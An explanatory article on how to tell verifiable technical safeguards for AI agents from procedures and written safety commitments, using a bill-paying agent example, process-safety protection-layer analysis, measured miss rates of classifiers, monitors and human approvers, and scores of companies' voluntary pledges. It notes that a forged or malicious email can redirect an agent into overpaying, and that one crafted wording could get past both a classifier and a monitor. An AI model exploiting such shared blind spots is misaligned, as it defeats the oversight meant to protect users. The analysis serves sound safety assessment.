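# Telling verifiable engineering safeguards from written safety commitments in AI systems

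## Safeguards, procedures and commitments

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe many things as safety measures, including software that blocks an action, training methods, review procedures for staff, and promises on a website. These differ in how they work and in how well an outsider can check whether they work. The differences are easy to miss because a company can use the same sentence, such as "our assistant will not overspend", for any of them.

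A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, such as an answer or a line of code. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using tools, browsing the web or moving money, with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company offers an agent that pays bills, under a rule that it must not send any one recipient more than $500 a day. One morning the agent pays a supplier $450. That afternoon an email brings a second invoice in that supplier's name, for $100, and the model proposes to pay it. What happens next depends on where the company has put the rule.

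### One payment limit in four forms

If the rule is only in the company's published policy, the $100 goes out, because the policy has no connection to the payment system. The customer may notice the breach on a statement and complain or sue, but only after the money has left.

The company can also write the rule into the instructions sent to the model with every request. A model that follows its instructions will usually not propose the second payment. If it does, the transfer goes through, because no other component checks the proposal against the rule. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a design for holding agents to agreements, observe that instructions and policies are text, which cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, or a malicious email may redirect it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this arrangement "soft enforcement". There, the prompt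 tells the model how much of its budget remains, and the limit holds only as long as the model keeps to it.

A third option is to train the model to respect spending limits, which makes forbidden proposals rarer but, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, does not guarantee compliance. Like an instruction, training cannot stop a proposal once the model has made it. A classifier, which is a separate trained model that judges whether a request, an answer or an action is harmful, can still block the $100 transfer at that point and probably will, but it sometimes errs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a classifier that examines each action of its coding agent before the action runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%. These were computer commands, not payments, so the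 figure does not apply to the $500 limit, but it shows that a working classifier can let through about one dangerous action in nine.

Models differ greatly in how far a company can rely on their conduct. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave each of 12 models a budget and 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were each asked nine times to pay again for data they had already bought; Opus declined every time, and Sonnet paid every time. The study has limits: the scored results come from one run per model and task, the budgets were small, and Chen, Hsieh and Fu's company operates the gateway through which the models ran.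 Most of the recorded scams were repeat charges and inflated prices, which is a somewhat different problem from a daily limit. Even so, the results vary so widely that a customer learns very little from being told only that "the model has instructions not to overspend".

The fourth form puts the rule in the payment software. The assistant submits a request for $100. The software adds this to the $450 already on record for the supplier, arrives at $550, and refuses the transfer. It does so whether the request came from an arithmetic error, a forged invoice or poor training. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that checks a daily spending limit before it settles a payment. In its experiments, the spending policy cut total spending by $150, or 27.3%, compared with the same payments without a policy. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded with the policy on, which *APEX* attributes to intended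 refusals of over-budget requests.

Commercial systems use the same arrangement. Fireblocks, a digital payments company, describes one in its documentation, *x402 agent spending controls*. The agent never holds the private keys that authorise a payment, so it has to request a signature from Fireblocks for each payment. Fireblocks applies the customer's limits at that point, and according to the documentation, "the agent enforces no spending limit of its own." The limits still depend on the software counting correctly and on the agent having no other way to pay. There are also rules that no check of this kind can enforce.

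### The basic terms

A safeguard is a measure in or around an AI system whose purpose is to stop or reduce a stated harm by its own operation. The payment software, the classifier and the training all fit this definition. So does the instruction, which looks like the published policy but acts on the model at every request without anyone having to do anything, though its strength depends entirely on the model. Many writers use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as any protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which would include a manager's review. The narrower sense is more useful for identifying what stops a payment.

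A procedural measure works only if people carry out a prescribed step, such as a review or a sign-off. The company might require a manager to approve any payment that would take a recipient over $500. Real systems often mix the two kinds. In *AESP* (2026), another design for agent payments, software checks each request against the agent's spending policies, approves it automatically if any one policy permits it, and sends it to a review subsystem if none does. Because one permissive policy is enough for approval, the design relies on the person in charge not to issue policies that are too broad. It also requires human authorisation for any change that widens an agent's permissions. Even if the software always applies a limit correctly, it can let through a ruinous payment if someone has approved a careless change to that limit.

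A commitment is a written statement that an organisation will or will not do something. The published $500 policy is a commitment. It may describe a safeguard that exists, one the company plans to build, or only an intention.

Checking any of these measures first takes a requirement, which is a statement of what the measure must achieve, precise enough that an observation could show it was not met. For example, "The total sent to any one recipient in a calendar day never exceeds $500" is a requirement, because payments of $550 to one supplier in a single day would show a failure. "The assistant will spend responsibly" is too vague to be a requirement, since no bank statement could show that this was false. A requirement can also allow for error, for instance by requiring a classifier to block at least 85% of the cases in a named test set.

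Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirement. Validation means checking that the requirement is the right one for preventing the harm. The payment limit could pass verification but fail validation because it doesn't limit the total sent. A thief who controls 20 accounts can have the assistant send $500 to each, taking $10,000 in a day without breaking the rule. In the design by Ciliberto and colleagues, a program checks a mathematical proof before each action. They acknowledge that enforcing an agreement cannot correct its terms if those are wrong. The sample contract in their paper limits a travel agent's total commitments, including fees, to 2,000 euros. A similar limit on the assistant's total payments would stop a thief from getting around the rule by using many accounts.

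Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs try to make it fail, for example by sending the assistant forged invoices to see whether it pays any. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. If the assistant's safety case covered household bills, a company that wanted to use the assistant for payroll would need a new safety case.

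### Two distinctions

A safeguard is technical if a mechanism operates at the moment of danger, and procedural if a person has to act. It is verified when evidence that someone other than its builder or operator can check shows that it meets its stated requirement under stated conditions. It is merely asserted when the only support is the word of whoever built or runs it. Both technical and procedural measures can be verified or merely asserted, though people often assume that anything made of software is proven and anything that depends on staff is just talk.

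Ciliberto and colleagues provide an example of a technical measure with evidence that others can check. They prove that their design keeps an agent within its agreed constraints whatever the agent does, and they have published proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step of a mathematical argument. The proof rests on stated assumptions that need their own evidence, including that the descriptions of the agent's tools match what the tools do.

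A technical measure can also be untested. An engineer might add the $500 limit to the payment software, and the company might release it without anyone attempting a transfer above $500. The code could contain an error that nobody knows about, such as ignoring payments in foreign currencies. Until someone tests the limit, the company can only assert that it works. Even when a maker has tested its product, customers often have only the maker's assertion. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* reports that developers who use a new Amazon payment service can set a spending limit before an agent runs, and that Amazon says its infrastructure enforces the limit. Amazon may have tested this thoroughly, but a reader who has only the statement cannot check those tests.

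Procedures can be tested. An auditor could check whether the manager approved every payment above $500 in the past year before it was made, then submit some forged invoices and count how many the manager refuses. The first check would show whether people carried out the step, and the second whether the step worked. Anthropic reports an experiment of the second kind. It had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, which asked for their approval before running commands. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one on display. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The approval procedure performed poorly in this test, though Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the classifier that outperformed the testers, and people may take more care with their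 own projects than in a test environment.

The remaining combination, a procedure that rests on assertion, is common in AI governance. On 29 September 2026, several large technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the signatories agreed to internal controls on their models, internal teams to verify that those controls work, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audit reports. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a later meeting between officials and the signatories, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards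 in place by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promise easier to check, but hiring an auditor would still provide little evidence about the models until the auditor had examined the controls and reported on them.

### Where the contrast comes from, and what turns on it

Since long before AI, safety engineers have ranked physical and technical controls above rules that workers must follow. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, explains that the higher-ranked controls are preferred because they work without much human interaction. AI policy has leaned toward written commitments since 2023, when leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. They add that most such initiatives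 remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

This difference matters when someone has to judge how risky a system is. Suppose the payment assistant proposes 100 forbidden transfers a year. If the company has only a published policy, an assessor should estimate that all 100 go through. If it has a classifier that blocks 89% of such transfers in a fair test, the estimate is 11. An untested limit in the software might stop all of them or none, and an assessor who estimates zero is taking the engineer's word for it. The cautious approach is to leave the limit out of the calculation until someone has tested it, though the company should keep it running in the meantime.

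A safeguard's measured catch rate may overstate what it adds if another safeguard already catches the same cases. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. If the company had used both checks in sequence and the testers had behaved as they did in the study, the checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A risk assessment that added the full 13.6% for human approval to the classifier's rate would have counted most of the testers' refusals twice.

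## The tests a measure must pass to count as a safeguard

Process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has a rule that prevents this kind of double counting. Analysts use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will happen, and they may give a safeguard credit in the calculation only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. According to GE Digital's *Safeguards and IPLs*, the documentation for a program that does these calculations, independent protection layers are a type of safeguard, and many safeguards do not qualify. A plant can keep a safeguard that doesn't qualify, but analysts can't give it credit.

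### What qualifies as an independent protection layer

The criteria come from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from causing harm, regardless of what started it or what the other layers do. A scenario is a chain of events from an initiating event, such as a broken controller, to a specific harm, such as a burst pipe.

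Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process safety consultancy, sets three minimum conditions for a protection layer. The layer must be effective, meaning it prevents the harm in the scenario being analyzed when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer the analyst has already credited. It must also be auditable, so that people can check periodically that it still works and fails no more often than its owner claims.

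GE Digital gives the example of a vessel that feeds liquid to other equipment. If the liquid runs too low, high pressure can reach that equipment and rupture it, so a controller monitors the level and closes a valve to prevent this. A low-level alarm and an operator who responds to it count as a protection layer against controller failure because the alarm has its own connections and hardware. If the alarm took its reading from the controller's sensor, a broken sensor would disable both.

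The Center's full list has seven attributes, including independence and auditability. Primatech explains the other five. Functionality means that the layer works in the conditions where the accident could occur and acts quickly enough to stop it. A classifier that takes two seconds to check a command would fail if the command ran after one second. Integrity means that the layer reduces the risk by the amount claimed, and reliability is the probability that it works as specified for a stated period. Access security makes it harder for anyone to change the layer without authorisation, which would rule out a spending limit that the agent could edit. Management of change is a formal process for reviewing, documenting and approving modifications before anyone makes them.

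*Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a conference paper that draws on more than 15 years of work with the method, reports that analysts, plant staff and the people who install the layers are often confused about these attributes.

The same device can qualify as a safeguard in one scenario and not in another. Primatech gives the example of a safeguard that needs an operator to act, which earns no credit if that same operator's error started the trouble. Nor does a safeguard that runs on a power supply earn credit in a scenario that begins when the supply fails. For the bill-paying agent, a manager's approval could count as a layer against a forged invoice that arrives by email, but not against a payment that the manager had wrongly told the agent to make. The statement "our classifier is a safeguard" is therefore incomplete without specifying the harm and how it would begin.

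A measure usually has to meet a minimum strength as well. By default, GE Digital's checklist requires a layer to be available at least 90% of the time and to cut the risk at least tenfold, though customers can change these settings. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier cut the number of dangerous commands about ninefold, just short of the tenfold minimum, and the human testers cut it by a factor of less than 1.2.

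### From failure rates to harm

Once the layers have qualified, the arithmetic is short. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, a 2023 paper on risk analysis for plants where people work with AI, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

**harm frequency = frequency of the initiating event × the product of the layers' probabilities of failure on demand**

A layer's probability of failure on demand is the share of times it fails when it needs to act. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists typical values of 0.01 for a control loop and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm.

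The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI system. A classifier checks each request and misses 5% of the harmful ones, so 50 get past it. A monitor, which is a second model that reads the whole exchange before the answer goes out, misses 10%. If the two fail independently, the monitor misses 10% of the 50, and five attempts succeed:

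1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

Now suppose that the developer built the monitor from the same model as the classifier and trained it on similar examples, so that requests which fool one tend to fool the other. Of the 50 attempts that the classifier missed, the monitor misses 80%:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

The share of attempts that get past both a classifier and a monitor is the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on the attempts the classifier missed. Using the monitor's overall miss rate instead can greatly underestimate how many attempts succeed. Suppose the classifier catches 950 of 1,000 attempts, and the monitor misses 40 of the remaining 50. If the monitor also misses 60 of the 950 that the classifier caught, its overall miss rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. That rate predicts 5 successful attempts, but 40 succeed, eight times as many. A test of the monitor alone might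 not reveal this problem.

In process safety, when one cause can defeat two layers, Primatech advises analysts to credit only one of them. They can choose the one that fails more often, to be cautious, or the one that has to act first. In the example, crediting only the monitor gives an estimate of 100 successful attempts, and crediting only the classifier gives 50. Both overestimate the true figure of 40, but that is much less dangerous than underestimating it at five.

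The final figure also needs a limit to compare it with. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, issued with industry and trade unions, contains such limits. It treats the risk from a single scenario that could kill between 11 and 50 people as broadly acceptable if the scenario's expected frequency is below one in ten million a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the acceptable level of risk as a key question for AI. Without a limit, a developer can calculate that five serious misuses a year will succeed and still not know whether to release the system.

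### How often AI safeguards share blind spots

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how much the failures of real AI safeguards overlap. The study used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, 560 of which were labeled as ones a safeguard should block. A set of 174 fixed rules searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and several language models judged the same actions.

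Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, about six actions would have got past both. In fact 29 did, about half of each judge's misses. The fixed rules alone missed more, 13.4%, but when Yang combined them with one of those judges, only seven dangerous actions got past both, close to the number expected from independent errors. This pair missed fewer actions than the two judges together because the rules and the judge mostly failed on different cases.

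A safeguard's accuracy when used alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will add to other safeguards. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the rule set, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when a referral to a human counted as a miss. The new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. But a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions when used alone, caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

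These results apply to written test cases, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Yang found no more overlap between the errors of the rules and the judges than chance would produce, but had too little data to establish that the two are independent. The rules also missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set of cloud and infrastructure cases they had not been written for, and independence is of little use in a layer that misses more than half of the dangerous actions.

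Shared blind spots are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, since people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. According to the paper, the problem is worse when one AI model builds a system, defends it and tests it, because all three roles share the same source of errors. Using a different model may not be enough. Yang found no clear advantage from pairing judges made by different companies when the comparison included only models with recorded versions.

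Training methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's capabilities, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure the correlation, but it shows why a developer can't assume that each training method is an independent safeguard.

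Some designers adjust the formula. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, multiplies the probabilities that an attack gets past each layer, then corrects the result for layers that all rely on interpreting the meaning of a conversation, since an attack that gets past one may get past the others. This is better than assuming independence, but the failure probabilities are estimates from earlier literature, and the correction depends on how much correlation the designer assumes. Running the same harmful cases through the whole set of safeguards measures more directly how often all the layers fail together.

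### Rankings of controls, and the trouble with "guardrail"

Safety engineers also rank types of control, as in the NIOSH hierarchy, which has five levels from most to least preferred: eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For the bill-paying agent, elimination would mean removing its ability to pay anyone, and substitution might mean letting it draft payments but not send them. The $500 limit in the payment software is an engineering control, and a manager's review is an administrative one. The nearest thing to protective equipment would be insurance, which limits the customer's loss after the other controls have failed.

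*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attempts a similar ranking for the most capable AI models. It puts measures that act on the training data first, followed by those in the model, the surrounding system and finally society at large, on the reasoning that a danger removed at the source cannot cause trouble later. This ordering needs care for current language models because it would place training a model to respect the $500 limit above the check in the payment software, even though the check is the stronger measure. A ranking helps a designer decide what to try first, but it cannot show how well a particular measure works.

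Developers' own categories also do not establish which measures count as safeguards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), which compares AI companies' practices with traditional safety engineering, found that companies' definitions of risk controls varied more than their definitions of capability levels. Google DeepMind, for example, separated security controls, which prevent the theft of a model, from deployment controls such as further training and filters. OpenAI described a hierarchy of controls closer to that of traditional safety engineering.

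Many people call all of these measures "guardrails". *New white paper* (2024), the University of York's announcement of a study of AI guardrails, questions whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways to control risk. *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026), by the digital agency dxw, makes the more practical objection that the word suggests a hard barrier, when the measure may only be a firmly worded instruction in a prompt or a second AI checking the first. Users may then believe that an event is impossible when nobody knows how likely it is.

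### Six questions to ask about an AI measure

The process safety criteria carry over to AI as six questions:

1. **Which harm does the measure address?** The answer should include how the harm would begin, because a measure that works against an honest mistake may fail against a thief.
2. **By what mechanism does it work?** This identifies what does the stopping, and whether another safeguard depends on the same component.
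3. **At what point does it act?** A measure that acts only after the harm can reduce the damage or help prevent a repeat, but it cannot prevent that instance.
4. **How strong is it?** The best answer is a miss rate on the cases that the other safeguards let through.
5. **What observation would show that it had failed?** If nothing would, the measure has no requirement that anyone can check.
6. **Who else can check?** If nobody can, the measure is merely asserted.

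The table applies these questions to eight common measures. The harms are examples, and the answers describe a typical version of each measure.

| Measure and harm | Mechanism and point of action | Strength | Sign of failure | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rule against deleting customer records | Text steers the model before it proposes an action | Varies with the model; unknown until tested | The model proposes a deletion | Anyone who can run the model with the same prompt |
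| Refusal training against weapons advice | Altered model makes harmful answers rarer as it writes them | Refusal rate on test requests | The model gives the advice | Anyone who can query the model |
| Output classifier against weapons advice | Separate model blocks an answer before the user sees it | Miss rate on harmful answers | A harmful answer reaches the user | Users see the combined result; testing the classifier alone takes special access |
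| Permission check against deleting customer records | Software compares each action with a list before it runs | Complete for actions that pass through it, if the code and list are right | One forbidden deletion goes through | Anyone with the code or a test account |
| Sandbox, an isolated computing environment, against an agent reaching outside systems | Isolation blocks outside connections throughout the run | High while the isolation holds, though several failed in 2026 | An unexpected outside connection | Someone with access to the network settings and logs |
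| Human approval against dangerous commands | A person reads and refuses a command before it runs | Share of planted dangerous commands refused | A person approves one | An auditor who can plant tests and read the records |
| Incident-reporting duty against repeated accidents | People report an accident after it happens | None against the first accident; depends on the response for later ones | An unreported accident comes to light | The body that receives the reports, if it has other sources |
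| Pledge to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous | Managers decide to stop after a stated warning sign | No failure rate to measure in advance | Training continues after the warning sign | Outsiders, if they can see both the warning sign and the training |

The first five measures are safeguards, while the last three depend on people to act. dxw fairly describes a system-prompt rule as asking the AI to behave. Such a rule can still earn some credit if someone tests it on the model being used, but that credit should lapse when the developer changes the model.

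A single forbidden deletion is enough to show that something is wrong with the permission check. The classifier is expected to miss sometimes, so one harmful answer isn't enough to judge whether it has become worse, and that judgment takes many cases.

Reporting duties and pledges should not reduce the estimate of how many harmful attempts will succeed, but they can still be useful. Incident reports can supply frequencies for the formula and show that two safeguards failed for the same reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access controls, continuous monitoring and if-then commitments as examples of risk mitigation. An if-then commitment is a promise to take certain steps if a model reaches a stated level of capability. All three may belong in a plan for managing risk, but the promise reduces risk only through the steps that people later take. An assessor can apply the six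 questions to each of those steps.

### Human action, attackers and maintenance

The test can count people as safeguards, despite the objection that it undervalues them. In process safety, AIChE's definition includes actions as well as devices, and GE Digital's program has a category for human protection layers. If a plant operator who answers an alarm can earn credit for a failure rate of one in ten, a person who approves an agent's commands should be able to earn the same credit.

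That is fair in principle, but the operator's figure does not transfer to the approver. The operator hears an alarm when something is already wrong and has a specific response to make, whereas the approver has to notice the rare harmful request in a long series of harmless ones, which the testers in Anthropic's experiment usually failed to do. The University of York says in its guidance on human control of autonomous systems that people need assurance that the human controls are effective and reliable, just as they do for the system's other properties.

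An estimate can also give credit for human review without anyone noticing. One of Yang's judges, listed in the records as GPT-5.5, sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. If every referral counts as a success, the judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions. If nobody reviews the referrals, or the reviewer approves them all, the figure is 9.8%. A company that quotes the lower figure is assuming that its reviewer stops every dangerous action referred to them, though it may never have measured how many they stop.

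A more serious objection is that the formula assumes stable failure rates. An attacker, unlike a valve, studies the safety system and looks for a way around it. In the invented example, someone might find one wording that gets past both the classifier and the monitor, then post it online. If all 1,000 attempts used that wording, all would succeed, even though neither safeguard had changed. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) identified a related problem in industrial plants. Layer of protection analysis assumes that the system running the plant and the system that shuts it down in an emergency will fail separately, and this assumption no longer holds once a cyber attack is possible.

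Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, conclude that estimating the probability of every failure is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against attackers who adapt. They recommend strategies that don't require failure rates. A system can switch to a safe state when something unusual happens, for example by handing over to a person. Designers can use several kinds of filter, reduce the number of ways into a system, and put barriers between users and sensitive data. Gutfraind and Bier also expect numerical methods to become more useful as data accumulate.

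Their argument limits the formula more than it limits the six questions. A miss rate from ordinary test cases is best treated as the rate to expect when nobody is trying hard to defeat the safeguard. A developer who expects determined attackers needs separate evidence from red teaming. The other five questions make sense without a failure rate. For example, asking about the mechanism may show that the classifier and the monitor both read the same text, so one cleverly worded message could defeat both.

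Another objection is that technical safeguards depend on procedures to keep working. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank before the vapour exploded. HSE made fully automatic overfill protection its benchmark for such tanks, but the recommendations also called for operators to review how they maintained their equipment, including how they periodically tested their overfill protection. If nobody tests an automatic shut-off, it may have stopped working months before a tank overfills.

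AI safeguards can change without anyone noticing. In Yang's study, one of the judges ran on a different model version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the change showed up only in the field that records which model answered each call. Miss rates can differ widely between versions. A judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.8% of the dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% of the same actions under slightly different instructions. A company that tested the older model and then updated it without retesting would have relied on a miss rate less than half the real one.

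Procedures of this kind are therefore part of the evidence for a safeguard's strength and should not count as an extra layer. A monthly test of the payment limit gives the assessor reason to believe that the limit still works, but the test does not itself stop a payment. If the company skips the tests, or changes the software without repeating them, the assessor should treat the limit as untested.

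## What can be checked about a written commitment

Suppose the company behind the bill-paying agent announces on its website that it will test the $500 limit every month. An outsider with access to the company's records can check whether and when the tests took place and who ran them. A saved copy of the web page will show whether the company later changed the promise.

None of this shows that the limit works. The company could keep its promise by running the test every month, even if the limit failed every time. It could also skip six tests in a row while the limit went on blocking every forbidden payment. Showing that the harm became less likely therefore takes separate evidence from showing that the company kept its promise.

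### What makes a promise checkable

In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. This promise is vague, because a company could claim to have kept it by hiring one more person or inviting the team to more meetings. Somebody could check the following version, in which the test and the numbers are invented.

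> From 1 March 2027, the company will run the Example Misuse Test on every new AI model before releasing it. If a model completes more than 20% of the harmful tasks in the test, the company will not release it until the head of trust and safety has approved the release in writing. The company will publish the test score and the signed decision within 14 days of the release. If it releases a model without this approval, it will withdraw the model within 24 hours and tell its customers why. It will announce any change to this promise 90 days before the change takes effect, give its reasons, and keep the old version online.

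The new version has seven features that the original lacks.

| Feature | In the rewritten promise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company is about to release a new model | Nobody can say when the duty begins |
| Threshold | The model completes more than 20% of the harmful tasks | The company sees the result first and then decides whether it is bad enough to matter |
| Date | 1 March 2027, and 14 days after each release | The company can always say that the work is under way |
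| Responsible person | The head of trust and safety | Each manager assumes that another one is dealing with it |
| Published evidence | The score and the signed decision | Outsiders have only the company's word |
| Consequence of breach | Withdrawal of the model and notice to customers | A breach costs nothing except some embarrassment |
| Rule for amendment | 90 days' notice, with reasons and the old text | The company can drop the promise on the day it would start to matter |

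The rewritten promise makes it possible to check whether the company did what it said, but the company could keep it without making anyone safer. The head of trust and safety might approve every model, or the test might leave out the most damaging kind of misuse. The company also runs the test itself, so readers still have to trust it to report the score accurately.

Precise commitments also have drawbacks. A company that must name a threshold may choose one that its models will never reach, and a test that is demanding in 2027 may be useless by 2028. A rule for amending the commitment deals with outdated tests better than vague wording does, because the company can replace the test in public and explain why.

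### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments covered red teaming, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on society's greatest problems. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

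The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers had to build a rubric. They divided the text into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about a phrase quoted from the commitments. One question, paraphrased, asks whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator produced 480 scores.

The researchers used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, policies, blog posts and the reports that accompany new models. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two researchers scored every item separately, each giving a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, and the whole group settled the disagreements. Wang and colleagues attribute much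 of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, which is evidence that they were hard to check.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7%, Microsoft with 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7% each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the promise rewritten above.

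Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the individual company scores it reports average about 17%. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, with an average of 34.4%. This is surprising because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them.

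A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so these figures don't measure the share of promises that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may have excellent protection for its model weights and say nothing about it, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so some disclosure is possible.

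High scores need the same care, because some companies met the wording of an indicator without showing that a harm had become less likely. The commitment to mark AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92.2%, but eight companies received full marks without making any audio or image models it could apply to. Every company received the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to the same government-run consortium, but the researchers could not tell whether anyone shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

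The study also doesn't compare what the companies did with what they would have done without making commitments. The early signatories scored 69% on average and the September group 44.6%, but the early signatories may already have been doing more before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name the evidence that would show completion and that companies report their actions publicly, for example six months after signing, which would help establish whether the commitments changed anything.

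### Company safety frameworks

Most of the leading developers have since written longer and more specific promises of their own. In September 2023, the British government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies, and leading companies did so on 27 October. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the government also suggested that companies state in advance the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow down or pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind.

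These documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, fall between a bare promise and a safeguard. A typical framework names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company commits to testing its models for that capability and to adding safeguards if a model reaches the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 frameworks describe safeguards for models in use, and 11 describe protection for model weights. Nine include capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. All 12 also explain how the company will update the framework, so the commitments can change.

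Companies word their commitments differently, which affects what an outsider can check. Meta's framework states that the company will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which makes the commitment hard to break. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capabilities. An outsider can see whether OpenAI has declared that a model reached that level and whether it described any safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether those safeguards were sufficient. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that the science is young and the company needs flexibility. This is reasonable, but that flexibility makes it harder to show that a threshold was crossed.

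Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how easily a company can take back a promise. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, along with Risk Reports about its models.

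Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help.

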